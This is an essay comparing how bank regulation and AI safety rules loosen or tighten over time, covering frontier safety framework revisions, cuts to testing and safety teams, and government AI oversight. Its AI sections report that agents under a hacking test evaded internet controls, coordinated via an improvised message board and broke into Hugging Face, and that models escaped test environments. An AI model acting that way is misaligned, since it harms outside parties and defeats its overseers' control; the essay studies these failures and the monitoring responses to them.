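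Up to 2024, the index shows no general loosening in calm years. Regulators tightened rules after a crisis, then relaxed them in about a dozen countries in 2020 to give banks some relief in the next emergency. They tightened them again in 2022 and 2023 without waiting for a banking crisis. The rules have moved in both directions, but not in a regular cycle.

This evidence may miss some of what the theory predicts, though. Ireland's largest tightening in the series came in early 2007, near the top of its boom, when its government was praising light-touch regulation. The two are compatible because the index records rules, not how firmly supervisors enforce them. The main database also doesn't separately record structural rules, such as those that keep ordinary banking apart from trading. The 30 years of data may also be too short to show a cycle that sometimes lasts 50 years.

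Ellis and colleagues also estimated how much tightening reduced risk. They measured risk as the extra capital that a country's financial firms would need if share prices fell by 40% in six months. After changes that made rules both stricter and more complex, this shortfall was about a third lower over the next two years. (The paper's abstract gives a smaller figure, equivalent to about 22%.) After changes that made rules stricter but not more complex, the reduction was smaller and faded within about a year.

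Banks may get around simple rules by moving risk elsewhere. In one case, American banking groups responded to Basel III by moving capital from lightly regulated subsidiaries into their banks. The banks' capital ratios rose by 5 to 8 percentage points, but the groups as a whole had no more capital than before. So after regulators tighten a rule, the safety margin can shrink again even if nobody loosens the rule.

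### What happened when the supervisors left

The effect of supervision is usually hard to measure, because regulators send more supervisors to riskier banks. In 1983, however, an office move reduced supervision for a reason unrelated to the banks' risk. The Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised thrifts (savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans) in five southern and south-western states. Its board wanted better transport links, so the bank moved to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move, and only two field supervisors were left for almost 500 thrifts.

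Kandrac and Schlusche (*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, 2021) treated the move as a natural experiment, meaning an event that changes conditions for some firms for reasons unrelated to them. They compared federally chartered thrifts in the five states with those in the rest of the country, before and after the move. All of these thrifts had to follow the same federal rules, so any gap that opened after the move was probably due to supervision. The figures here come from an earlier draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018).

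Examinations per thrift held steady nationally but fell by 28% in the five states. Supervision there fell by even more, because many of the remaining examinations took part of a day instead of several days.

| Outcome | Thrifts that lost supervision, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Risky property investments, average after the move | Higher by 3.5 to 5% of assets |
| Risky property investments, end of 1985 | Higher by more than 7% of assets |
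| Total assets | 15–21% more growth |
| Odds of failure | 30% higher |

The average thrift had capital worth only about 3.5% of its assets, so modest losses on the extra property loans could wipe that capital out. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused roughly 24 additional failures and cost the government's insurance fund about $5.4 billion. Failures also cost more in these states, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

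Meanwhile, the thrifts' published accounts made them look as if they were becoming safer. Their reported capital rose by 0.2 to 0.4% of assets relative to other thrifts, but they had padded it with accounting items such as goodwill and losses they had not yet recognised. Their core capital fell by about 1% of assets.

The oil and property boom in Texas at the time does not seem to explain the results, which barely changed when Kandrac and Schlusche left out Texas. Thrifts in Arkansas also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, although neither state depended much on oil. Similar commercial banks in the five states had a different supervisor and showed no such increase in risk-taking. In early 1986, other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations, and the thrifts' extra risk-taking stopped growing.

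The episode shows what can follow if a government relaxes supervision, but it is not an example of one doing so in good times, since a badly planned move caused the staff to leave. The effect may have been unusually large, because almost all the supervisors left at once and Congress had recently allowed thrifts to make riskier loans.

Less drastic changes also seem to matter. *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017) reports that banks borrowed more relative to their capital after regulators closed nearby field offices, especially if the closure meant a longer drive for supervisors. Strict supervision doesn't necessarily hold back business, however. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser found that large banks that received more attention from supervisors held safer loans without growing more slowly or earning less. In *The Death of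 a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz found that thrifts increased their lending to small businesses by about 10% after the government abolished their supervisor and moved them to a stricter one.

### The case for loosening

Some legal scholars think the main mistake happens after the crash, when governments regulate too much. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), Romano argues that legislators in a crisis must be seen to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they adopt proposals already written for a different problem. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, required company boards to have independent audit committees, although research had found little evidence that these prevented bad audits. The Dodd-Frank Act ran to 848 pages and ordered regulators to write 400 rules. By the Act's first anniversary,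 regulators had missed 104 deadlines.

Romano argues that greater expertise would not solve the problem, because finance changes faster than anyone can study it. Specialists spent years on the international standards that preceded Basel III, and those failed in 2008 as well. Bad rules are also hard to remove. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from one expensive Sarbanes-Oxley requirement. If Romano is right, we should expect sensible governments to loosen many rules in calm years, because by then they have had time to learn which ones don't work.

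Some evidence suggests that the post-2008 rules achieved little. *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short* cites research by Natasha Sarin and Larry Summers, who found that the rules had no material effect on market measures of bank risk, such as the volatility of banks' shares. This conflicts with the results of Ellis and colleagues. Even if Sarin and Summers are right, governments could conclude either that the rules are unnecessary or that they are too weak.

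Coffee accepts that crisis laws contain mistakes but thinks governments usually fix them quickly and then keep cutting the laws back. Some of the cuts can't be corrections. The Dodd-Frank Act told regulators to limit bonuses that reward bankers for taking risks. They drafted rules but had not adopted any by 2018, so nobody had learned from experience that the limits didn't work.

McDonnell compared three views of American history: that governments regulate too much after crises, that they deregulate too much in booms, and that they do both. He concluded that the third view fits best, and that the two errors roughly cancel out over the long run. Even so, protection could be missing in the years when it matters most.

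### Telling correction from erosion

The timing of a change doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict that governments will loosen rules in calm years. It is more useful to ask whether the case for the change would still be convincing in a bad year, and what happened to risk afterwards.

A change Congress made in 2018 shows how hard this can be. The Dodd-Frank Act had placed banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter rules. Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, although it let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for some banks above $100 billion. Coffee thinks the old threshold was probably too low and the new one may be too high. Inflation since 2010 would have justified raising it only to about $58 billion.

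*Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz) followed 91 American banking groups from 2015 to early 2020. The large banks that benefited from the 2018 law spent less on compliance and made higher profits, but they also took more risk. Both supporters and critics of the law can cite these results. Deciding between them would require knowing how much the extra risk would cost in a crisis, and the data end just as the 2020 crisis began.

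In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed with about $209 billion in assets, which put it under the new threshold. In its own review, the Federal Reserve attributed the failure partly to weaker standards after the 2018 law and less assertive supervision. It also found that supervisors had noticed some of the bank's problems but hadn't pushed hard enough to get them fixed, so stricter rules alone might not have saved the bank.

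The right baseline for judging whether rules have loosened is also open to dispute. *Regulation and Deregulation* asks whether the restrictions in an old law are still the proper baseline once the market has changed. If banks invent a product that the law doesn't cover, protection weakens even though no one has loosened a rule.

### American rules since 2025

The United States is now loosening its bank rules again. In November 2025 regulators cut the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio, which limits how much the largest banks can borrow regardless of how safe their assets are. They estimated this would lower required capital by less than 2% for the banking groups, but by more than a quarter for their bank subsidiaries. Regulators have also weakened their plans for the last part of Basel III. In 2023 they proposed raising the largest banks' capital requirements by about 19%, but in 2024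 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a version that would raise them by 9%.

Supervision is shrinking too. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told staff that her division in Washington would lose about 30% of its positions by the end of 2026. The government had already stopped using one of its main powers over firms that are not banks. After 2008 a council of regulators designated four such firms, including the insurers AIG and MetLife, as important enough to the financial system to need stricter oversight. A court overturned one designation, and the council had withdrawn the other three by October 2018. In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs the council, said it would give more weight to economic growth.

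Complacency after a long calm doesn't explain the timing well, because three sizeable American banks had failed in spring 2023. Politics fits better, since most of these changes followed the change of government in January 2025. *Presidential Pendulums in Finance* argues that recent presidents have learned to regulate and deregulate through informal means, which may make the cycle faster. But regulators had retreated on Basel III before the 2024 election, under heavy pressure from the banks, so lobbying probably mattered too.

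Other countries have responded differently. Switzerland has proposed much higher capital requirements for UBS, which took over Credit Suisse when it collapsed in 2023. The European Union is raising requirements for many large banks while trying to simplify its rules. Coffee had noted earlier that Europe was slower than the United States both to pass reforms and to undo them, and suggested this was because no single party can win control of the whole EU.

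The change to the leverage ratio is the most plausible correction. Giannetti, Jotikasthira and two colleagues found in 2024 that leverage limits had made banks less able to trade corporate bonds, which worsened the market's troubles at the start of the pandemic. That reason for loosening the limits doesn't depend on how long it has been since the last crisis. Ellis and colleagues still warn that the American rollback as a whole may go too far, although their data provide little direct evidence about changes this recent.

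The cuts to supervision are harder to justify as a correction, given the evidence that supervisors reduce risk without reducing lending much. But losing 30% of positions at headquarters is very different from losing almost every supervisor in the field, so we can't use the Little Rock case to estimate how much risk the smaller cut will add.

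## Have AI companies loosened their safety rules when nothing went wrong?

AI companies loosened several of their safety rules and tightened others between 2023 and mid-2026, when the public knew of few serious incidents. Competition and difficulty applying the rules explain the timing of the loosening, and the companies' stated reasons for it, better than a growing belief that the danger had passed. Complacency is a more plausible explanation for how OpenAI handled a series of warning signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July 2026.

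In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Whether this ended the period without a major incident depends on how much harm counts as major.

### Three years of revisions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first companies to publish frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, the strictest level it has defined in detail, includes filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons and extra protection against the theft of model weights.

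| Date | Change | Direction | Stated reason | Nearest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework, with a commitment to pause if safeguards aren't ready | Tighter | New risks could emerge rapidly | Britain's AI summit, six weeks later |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | Tighter | To track and guard against catastrophic risks | Leadership crisis a month earlier |
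| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework | Tighter | To spot dangerous abilities early | Seoul AI summit, days later |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic's version 2.0 doubles the interval between tests and widens an exception for rivals' behaviour | Looser | Rushed tests were worse (for the interval) | Review of the first year, when tests ran three days late |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind adds recommended security levels and an approach to deceptive AI | Mostly tighter | Lessons from the first version | Paris AI summit, days later |
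| Mar 2025 | Anthropic's version 2.1 adds a weapons threshold and splits its AI research threshold in two | Tighter | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | None obvious |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI's second framework adds a clause on rivals and stops tracking persuasion | Looser | Sharper focus on the most severe risks | Release of its o3 model the next day |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic's version 2.2 narrows the list of thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Looser | Described as a minor revision | Release of Claude Opus 4 eight days later |
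| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic activates ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | Tighter | It couldn't rule out dangerous abilities | Test results |
| Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Tighter | New research on the risk | None obvious |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic's version 3.0 drops the pause commitment and adds regular risk reports | Looser on future safeguards, tighter on disclosure | One company can't control the risk alone | Models close to an old threshold |
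| Apr–July 2026 | Anthropic's versions 3.1 to 3.4 redefine thresholds and strengthen outside review | Mixed | Clearer wording and better-aimed thresholds | Readers' comments on version 3.0 |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and widens monitoring | Tighter | The Hugging Face incident and a new model's abilities | The same two events |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI shelves a planned release | Tighter | The model fell short in alignment tests | Test results |
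| Nov 2026 | Anthropic reveals a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | Tighter | Time to improve security and alignment | Stock-market debut less than two weeks earlier |

In May 2025 Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard and then applied it to Claude Opus 4, all within eight days. The only insiders the standard had previously not required protection against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, without being sure that the model needed it. Protection in practice therefore rose that month, but Anthropic had made the standard easier to meet just before it had to meet it.

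### Less time for testing

OpenAI published its second Preparedness Framework, with its clause on rivals' releases, in April 2025. Four days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was giving testers much less time than before. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had less than a week with o3. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that it took two months of testing to find some of the model's dangerous abilities.

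OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Computers can now run some tests in hours that used to take people weeks, so the amount of testing may have fallen much less than the time spent on it. But other tests can't be hurried. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models could help people with dangerous biology, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

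The Financial Times attributed the shorter testing mainly to competitive pressure. If so, an accident at one company might not bring back longer testing unless it also led competitors to slow down.

### Safety teams that closed

OpenAI has closed or reorganised several safety teams. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

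In the most recent case, the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI moved many of the affected staff to other teams, so closing a team doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people do the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave one of the few public headcounts in August 2024, when he said that the number of people there working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Outsiders would need regular figures, including how many models each team has to check, to tell whether oversight has kept up.

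Some former employees describe complacency. Barkett and colleagues cite public accounts by Kokotajlo, Leike and William Saunders, all of whom left OpenAI. In several such accounts, standards slipped as one deployment after another passed without visible trouble. These accounts are direct evidence of what people inside the company saw. But researchers who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and they also describe pressure to launch products.

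### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under earlier versions, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model reached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund compared the old and new policies in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI.

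| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic implied that it would pause | No commitment to pause |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Required at a higher threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can do AI research | Written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Higher threshold, and a written case only recommended |
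| Disclosure | Mainly reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a public roadmap of safety goals |

The roadmap's goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its own progress towards them. The company also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better than its own, if it can do so at a similar cost.

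Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger to society depends on what every leading developer does. If a careful company pauses while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

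Anthropic also had trouble applying the old rules because it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but such ambiguous results were unlikely to persuade them. Meanwhile, the American government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

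The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but became more positive after studying it. They emphasise that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The old commitment to pause was also weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but from version 2.0 it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they would rather it were open about its limits than leave in place a promise it would probably break.

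Still, Anthropic has changed its default. Its old policy set out strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals had none. Its new policy starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If rivals do nothing, Anthropic could end up with the same safeguards under either policy. But under the old one, it would have had to invoke an exception to weaken them, and it had promised to press the American government for regulation if it used that exception.

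Version 3.0 left current protection unchanged but removed part of the promise to strengthen it as models became more dangerous, which makes protection more likely to fall behind the danger.

Critics think that even a weak promise was worth having. If Anthropic had released a model without the required safeguards, it would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. If it instead published a report that called the risk unacceptable but defended the release, the reaction would probably be milder. Rivals could also back away from their own commitments without publishing such reports. Some critics also argue that the commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests, and that the company let people believe it was binding.

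The new disclosures depend mostly on Anthropic's own judgment, because it sets its goals, assesses its progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have made more firm commitments with little downside, such as minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. In April 2026 Anthropic partly addressed the criticism in version 3.2 of its safety policy. This version lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

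On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that it was becoming difficult to rule this out with confidence. The company abolished that threshold two weeks later, which looks awkward. Under version 3.4 of its safety policy, a model reaches the new threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

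Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and its new risk reports cover similar ground. So it kept most of the disclosure tied to the old threshold but dropped the duty to show that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Version 3.0 also dropped all references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as an ability to keep assessing. Anthropic gave no explanation in the policy, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to see catastrophic harm from cyber operations as unlikely. Anthropic had disclosed the Chinese hacking campaign only three months before version 3.0, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months after it. This change resembles complacency more than any other in version 3.0, although Anthropic continued to test its models' hacking abilities.

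### Learning or normalisation?

Barkett and colleagues propose that revisions to safety rules suggest learning when they follow safety findings and normalisation when they follow competitive events. They also predict that normalisation would make the wording more permissive over time and entrench clauses about competitors, while learning would make capability thresholds more precise or stricter.

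Some rule changes look like the result of learning. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval after reviewing a year of tests, and adopted its stricter ASL-3 safeguards after getting test results it couldn't interpret with confidence. In March 2025 it added a threshold for weapons programmes, though no accident had prompted this. A company that was only growing more relaxed would have had little reason to tighten its rules in a quiet period.

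The clauses about competitors fit normalisation better. Anthropic's exception for rivals covered only extreme emergencies in 2023, and the company broadened it in October 2024. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI added its own clause about competitors two months later. By February 2026, rivals' actions had become central to Anthropic's decisions about stronger safeguards. All three companies moved in the same direction within about 16 months. They may have done so because they learned that acting alone has limits, so the trend doesn't settle whether normalisation was the cause.

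Version 3.0 is especially hard to classify. Anthropic cited what it had learned from its tests, how it expected rivals to behave and the political climate. It didn't argue that the absence of accidents showed the danger was small.

Dates alone are also a poor guide to why a company revised its rules, because AI companies release models so often. If the three companies together released a notable model every three weeks, every date would be within 11 days of a release, so a researcher could find a competitive event near any revision, whatever caused it. Researchers could test whether revisions fall closer to releases than randomly chosen dates do, or look for internal documents that show when work on each revision began.

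If complacency were the main cause, we would expect companies to loosen their rules more often as the period without serious incidents went on. The four clearest cases came in October 2024, April 2025, May 2025 and February 2026. The gaps between them were about six, one and nine months. This shows no acceleration, but four cases are far too few to establish a pattern.

Barkett and colleagues say that their test only partly distinguishes the two explanations and that they can't offer conclusive evidence. The full evidence of normalisation usually comes out only after a disaster, when investigators can trace the decisions that led to it. It is also hard to tell a worrying anomaly from ordinary behaviour in AI, whereas a NASA engineer could measure the damage to an O-ring. AI companies are much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, but awareness may not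 be enough if the incentives stay the same.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe several earlier warnings.

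| Date | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
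| 4–5 July | The agents' activity took down an internal service, and responders found that its security had been breached | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents regained access to the internet | Nobody intervened |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI connected the breach to its agents until 20 July |
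| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigating |

The events of May and June were near misses, since agents had got around their controls without causing major harm to anyone outside OpenAI. The break-in came about seven weeks after the first signs and two weeks after the June alert. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs.

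Poor communication explains part of the failure. The responders on 27 June had identified the message board, according to OpenAI's technical report. But when the service went down in July, the people in charge of the response didn't know about it or understand why it mattered. Warnings before the Three Mile Island accident similarly did not reach everyone who needed them.

The test itself may also have made the warnings easier to dismiss. When staff ask agents to find and exploit security flaws, an alert about suspicious activity may look like evidence that the test is working. NASA's engineers similarly came to regard damaged O-rings as an expected result of flying the shuttle. In early July OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests, but did not work out why agents with separate tasks were cooperating.

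None of this shows that a quiet period had made the staff careless. They investigated the June alert and took the compromised service offline on the day they found the breach. OpenAI also had a gap in its safeguards that didn't depend on how careful the staff were. It already used automated monitors to read models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

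OpenAI had deliberately switched off some other protections to measure the models' full abilities. In later tests, adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. So OpenAI had effective safeguards but was running its most capable models without them. That may have been reasonable when models were too weak to escape from a test, but OpenAI had not updated the practice to match their growing abilities.

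Other companies had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from Google, Meta and other companies also escaped from internal test environments that summer. If several companies had the same trouble at about the same time, the cause is more likely to be a sudden increase in model capabilities than carelessness at OpenAI alone. But OpenAI's disclosure also gave the others a reason to search harder, so better detection may explain some of the clustering.

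### What the companies did afterwards

OpenAI tightened its rules after the July incident. It paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, whenever the model uses tools during reinforcement learning or tests.

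OpenAI also now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule they would need evidence that it was safe to continue. NASA had also once required evidence of safety, before the managers responsible for *Challenger* reversed the burden of proof.

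The new monitoring increases OpenAI's computing needs by about 20%, according to Constantin (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Constantin also reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The same day, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

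OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to both the incident and, separately, early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Because the framework requires a halt at that threshold, the company might have paused some training even if the Hugging Face incident had never happened.

The new monitoring covers models no more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which existed before the incident, so the incident is the more likely reason for it. OpenAI's stricter rule, to monitor models as capable as Astra whenever they use tools, is probably due more to the new findings about Astra. Either cause, or both, could have led to the pause in training.

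Anthropic tightened its practices too, but said no incident had forced it to. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He attributed the delay mainly to the time needed to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, not to any security incident or credible concern about one (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

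Johnson adds that Anthropic had postponed some releases because its misuse filters weren't good enough for more capable models, and had given outside evaluators, including METR, access similar to its employees'. Amodei had already argued in September that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Concern about growing capabilities could therefore explain the tightening even if the incidents had no effect.

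These delays seem to conflict with the reasoning behind version 3.0. In February, Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone could make the world less safe. Nine months later, it accepted a delay that Amodei called very substantial in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that competition can also raise standards, if good safety practices help a company recruit staff and rivals feel they have to match those practices.

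Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had clearly relaxed its precautions by early December. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy. That version predates the discovery of the Hugging Face incident, so Anthropic's later precautions were mostly changes in practice. In October, it met a goal to improve its internal search for ways around its biological-weapons filters, nearly three months ahead of schedule. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* still described containment during research and close monitoring of models used inside the company.

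Less than five months had passed since OpenAI detected the incident, which is too soon to test whether caution fades. After a disaster, flood insurance take-up returned to normal only after several years. The extra computing cost of OpenAI's monitoring will be worth tracking, because managers will see it every day, even in years when the monitors find nothing serious.

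## Have governments loosened AI rules and oversight in quiet times?

Governments loosened some AI rules between 2023 and mid-2026 and tightened others, sometimes within weeks of each other. They all saw roughly the same incidents, so a quiet period can't explain why the US federal government dropped its rules while California and New York wrote new ones. Changes of government, rivalry between countries and lobbying explain more. Public oversight in the United States and the EU has also fallen behind, because the bodies that check AI models gained little money or staff while the models improved quickly.

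| Date | Change | Direction | Nearest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | US executive order makes developers of the largest models report safety tests | Tighter | Britain's AI summit, two days later |
| Aug 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Tighter | End of three years of negotiation |
| Jan 2025 | President Trump revokes the 2023 order | Looser | Change of government |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Looser | Same change of government |
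| Aug 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin, with a code of practice | Tighter | Date set in 2024 |
| Aug 2025 | Colorado postpones its AI law | Looser | Start date six months away |
| Sept 2025 | California adopts SB 53 | Tighter | Expert report three months earlier |
| Dec 2025 | New York adopts the RAISE Act | Tighter | Legislature had passed it in June |
| July 2026 | EU postpones duties for high-risk systems and bans some sexual deepfakes | Mostly looser | Start date weeks away |
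| Aug 2026 | European Commission gains power to inspect and fine model developers | Tighter | Date set in 2024 |

### A new president and a narrower remit

Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this in July 2024, about eight months after Biden signed the order, so the decision hardly depended on whether serious incidents occurred later that year. Mehta describes the July 2025 AI Action Plan as deregulatory, and notes that neither CAISI nor the agency that handles export controls can require developers to report AI incidents.

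The US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This narrowed the institute's remit but repealed no rule, since the institute never had the power to block a release. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the centre, described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and said its duties now include protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Some safety advocates were still relieved. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name.

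Funding has been the tighter limit on CAISI, which received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The think tank IFP also counts a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brings the 2026 budget to about $15 million. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and that carrying out all its tasks under the Action Plan would take up to $84 million. At IFP's figure of about $350,000 per technical employee, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing power.

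The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, nearly twice the previous amount, partly to test Chinese models. It prepared the request before Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how well AI could carry out cyberattacks, which suggests it did not think the danger had passed. But it had given CAISI the extra work in July 2025 without the means to do it. IFP found that the government was largely unprepared when the two models came out, despite more than a year of warnings. Officials hastily set up a task force and called in the heads of banks, while the agency that defends critical infrastructure still lacked access to Mythos weeks later.

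Staffing is harder to follow than funding. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently, which would have severely depleted the institute's staff. In April 2026, the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months.

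CAISI also became less open while the period was still quiet. On 26 June a senator wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). The centre's website lists an assessment of a Chinese model released that month, so the halt may not have covered everything. The administration was telling the public less about AI's dangers even though it was paying more attention to them. The same letter cites an executive order of 2 June on AI innovation and security, which gave tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other agencies.

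### Rules postponed before they began

The EU has delayed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. Developers of stand-alone systems were due to comply from August 2026 and now have until 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI built into products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The amending law, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives its reasons in 47 opening paragraphs, and a lack of accidents isn't one of them. The lawmakers attributed the delay to technical standards that weren't ready and member states that were late setting up their authorities. Neither reason depends on the accident record, so the delay looks more like a response to trouble applying the law than complacency.

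Late standards only partly explain the delay. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's original proposal made the length of the delay depend on whether standards and other support were ready. The final law has fixed dates, so companies get the full delay even if the standards arrive early. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they also suit companies that just wanted more time.

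Some products will also remain exempt after the delay ends. If a developer lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring tool that first goes on sale to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years.

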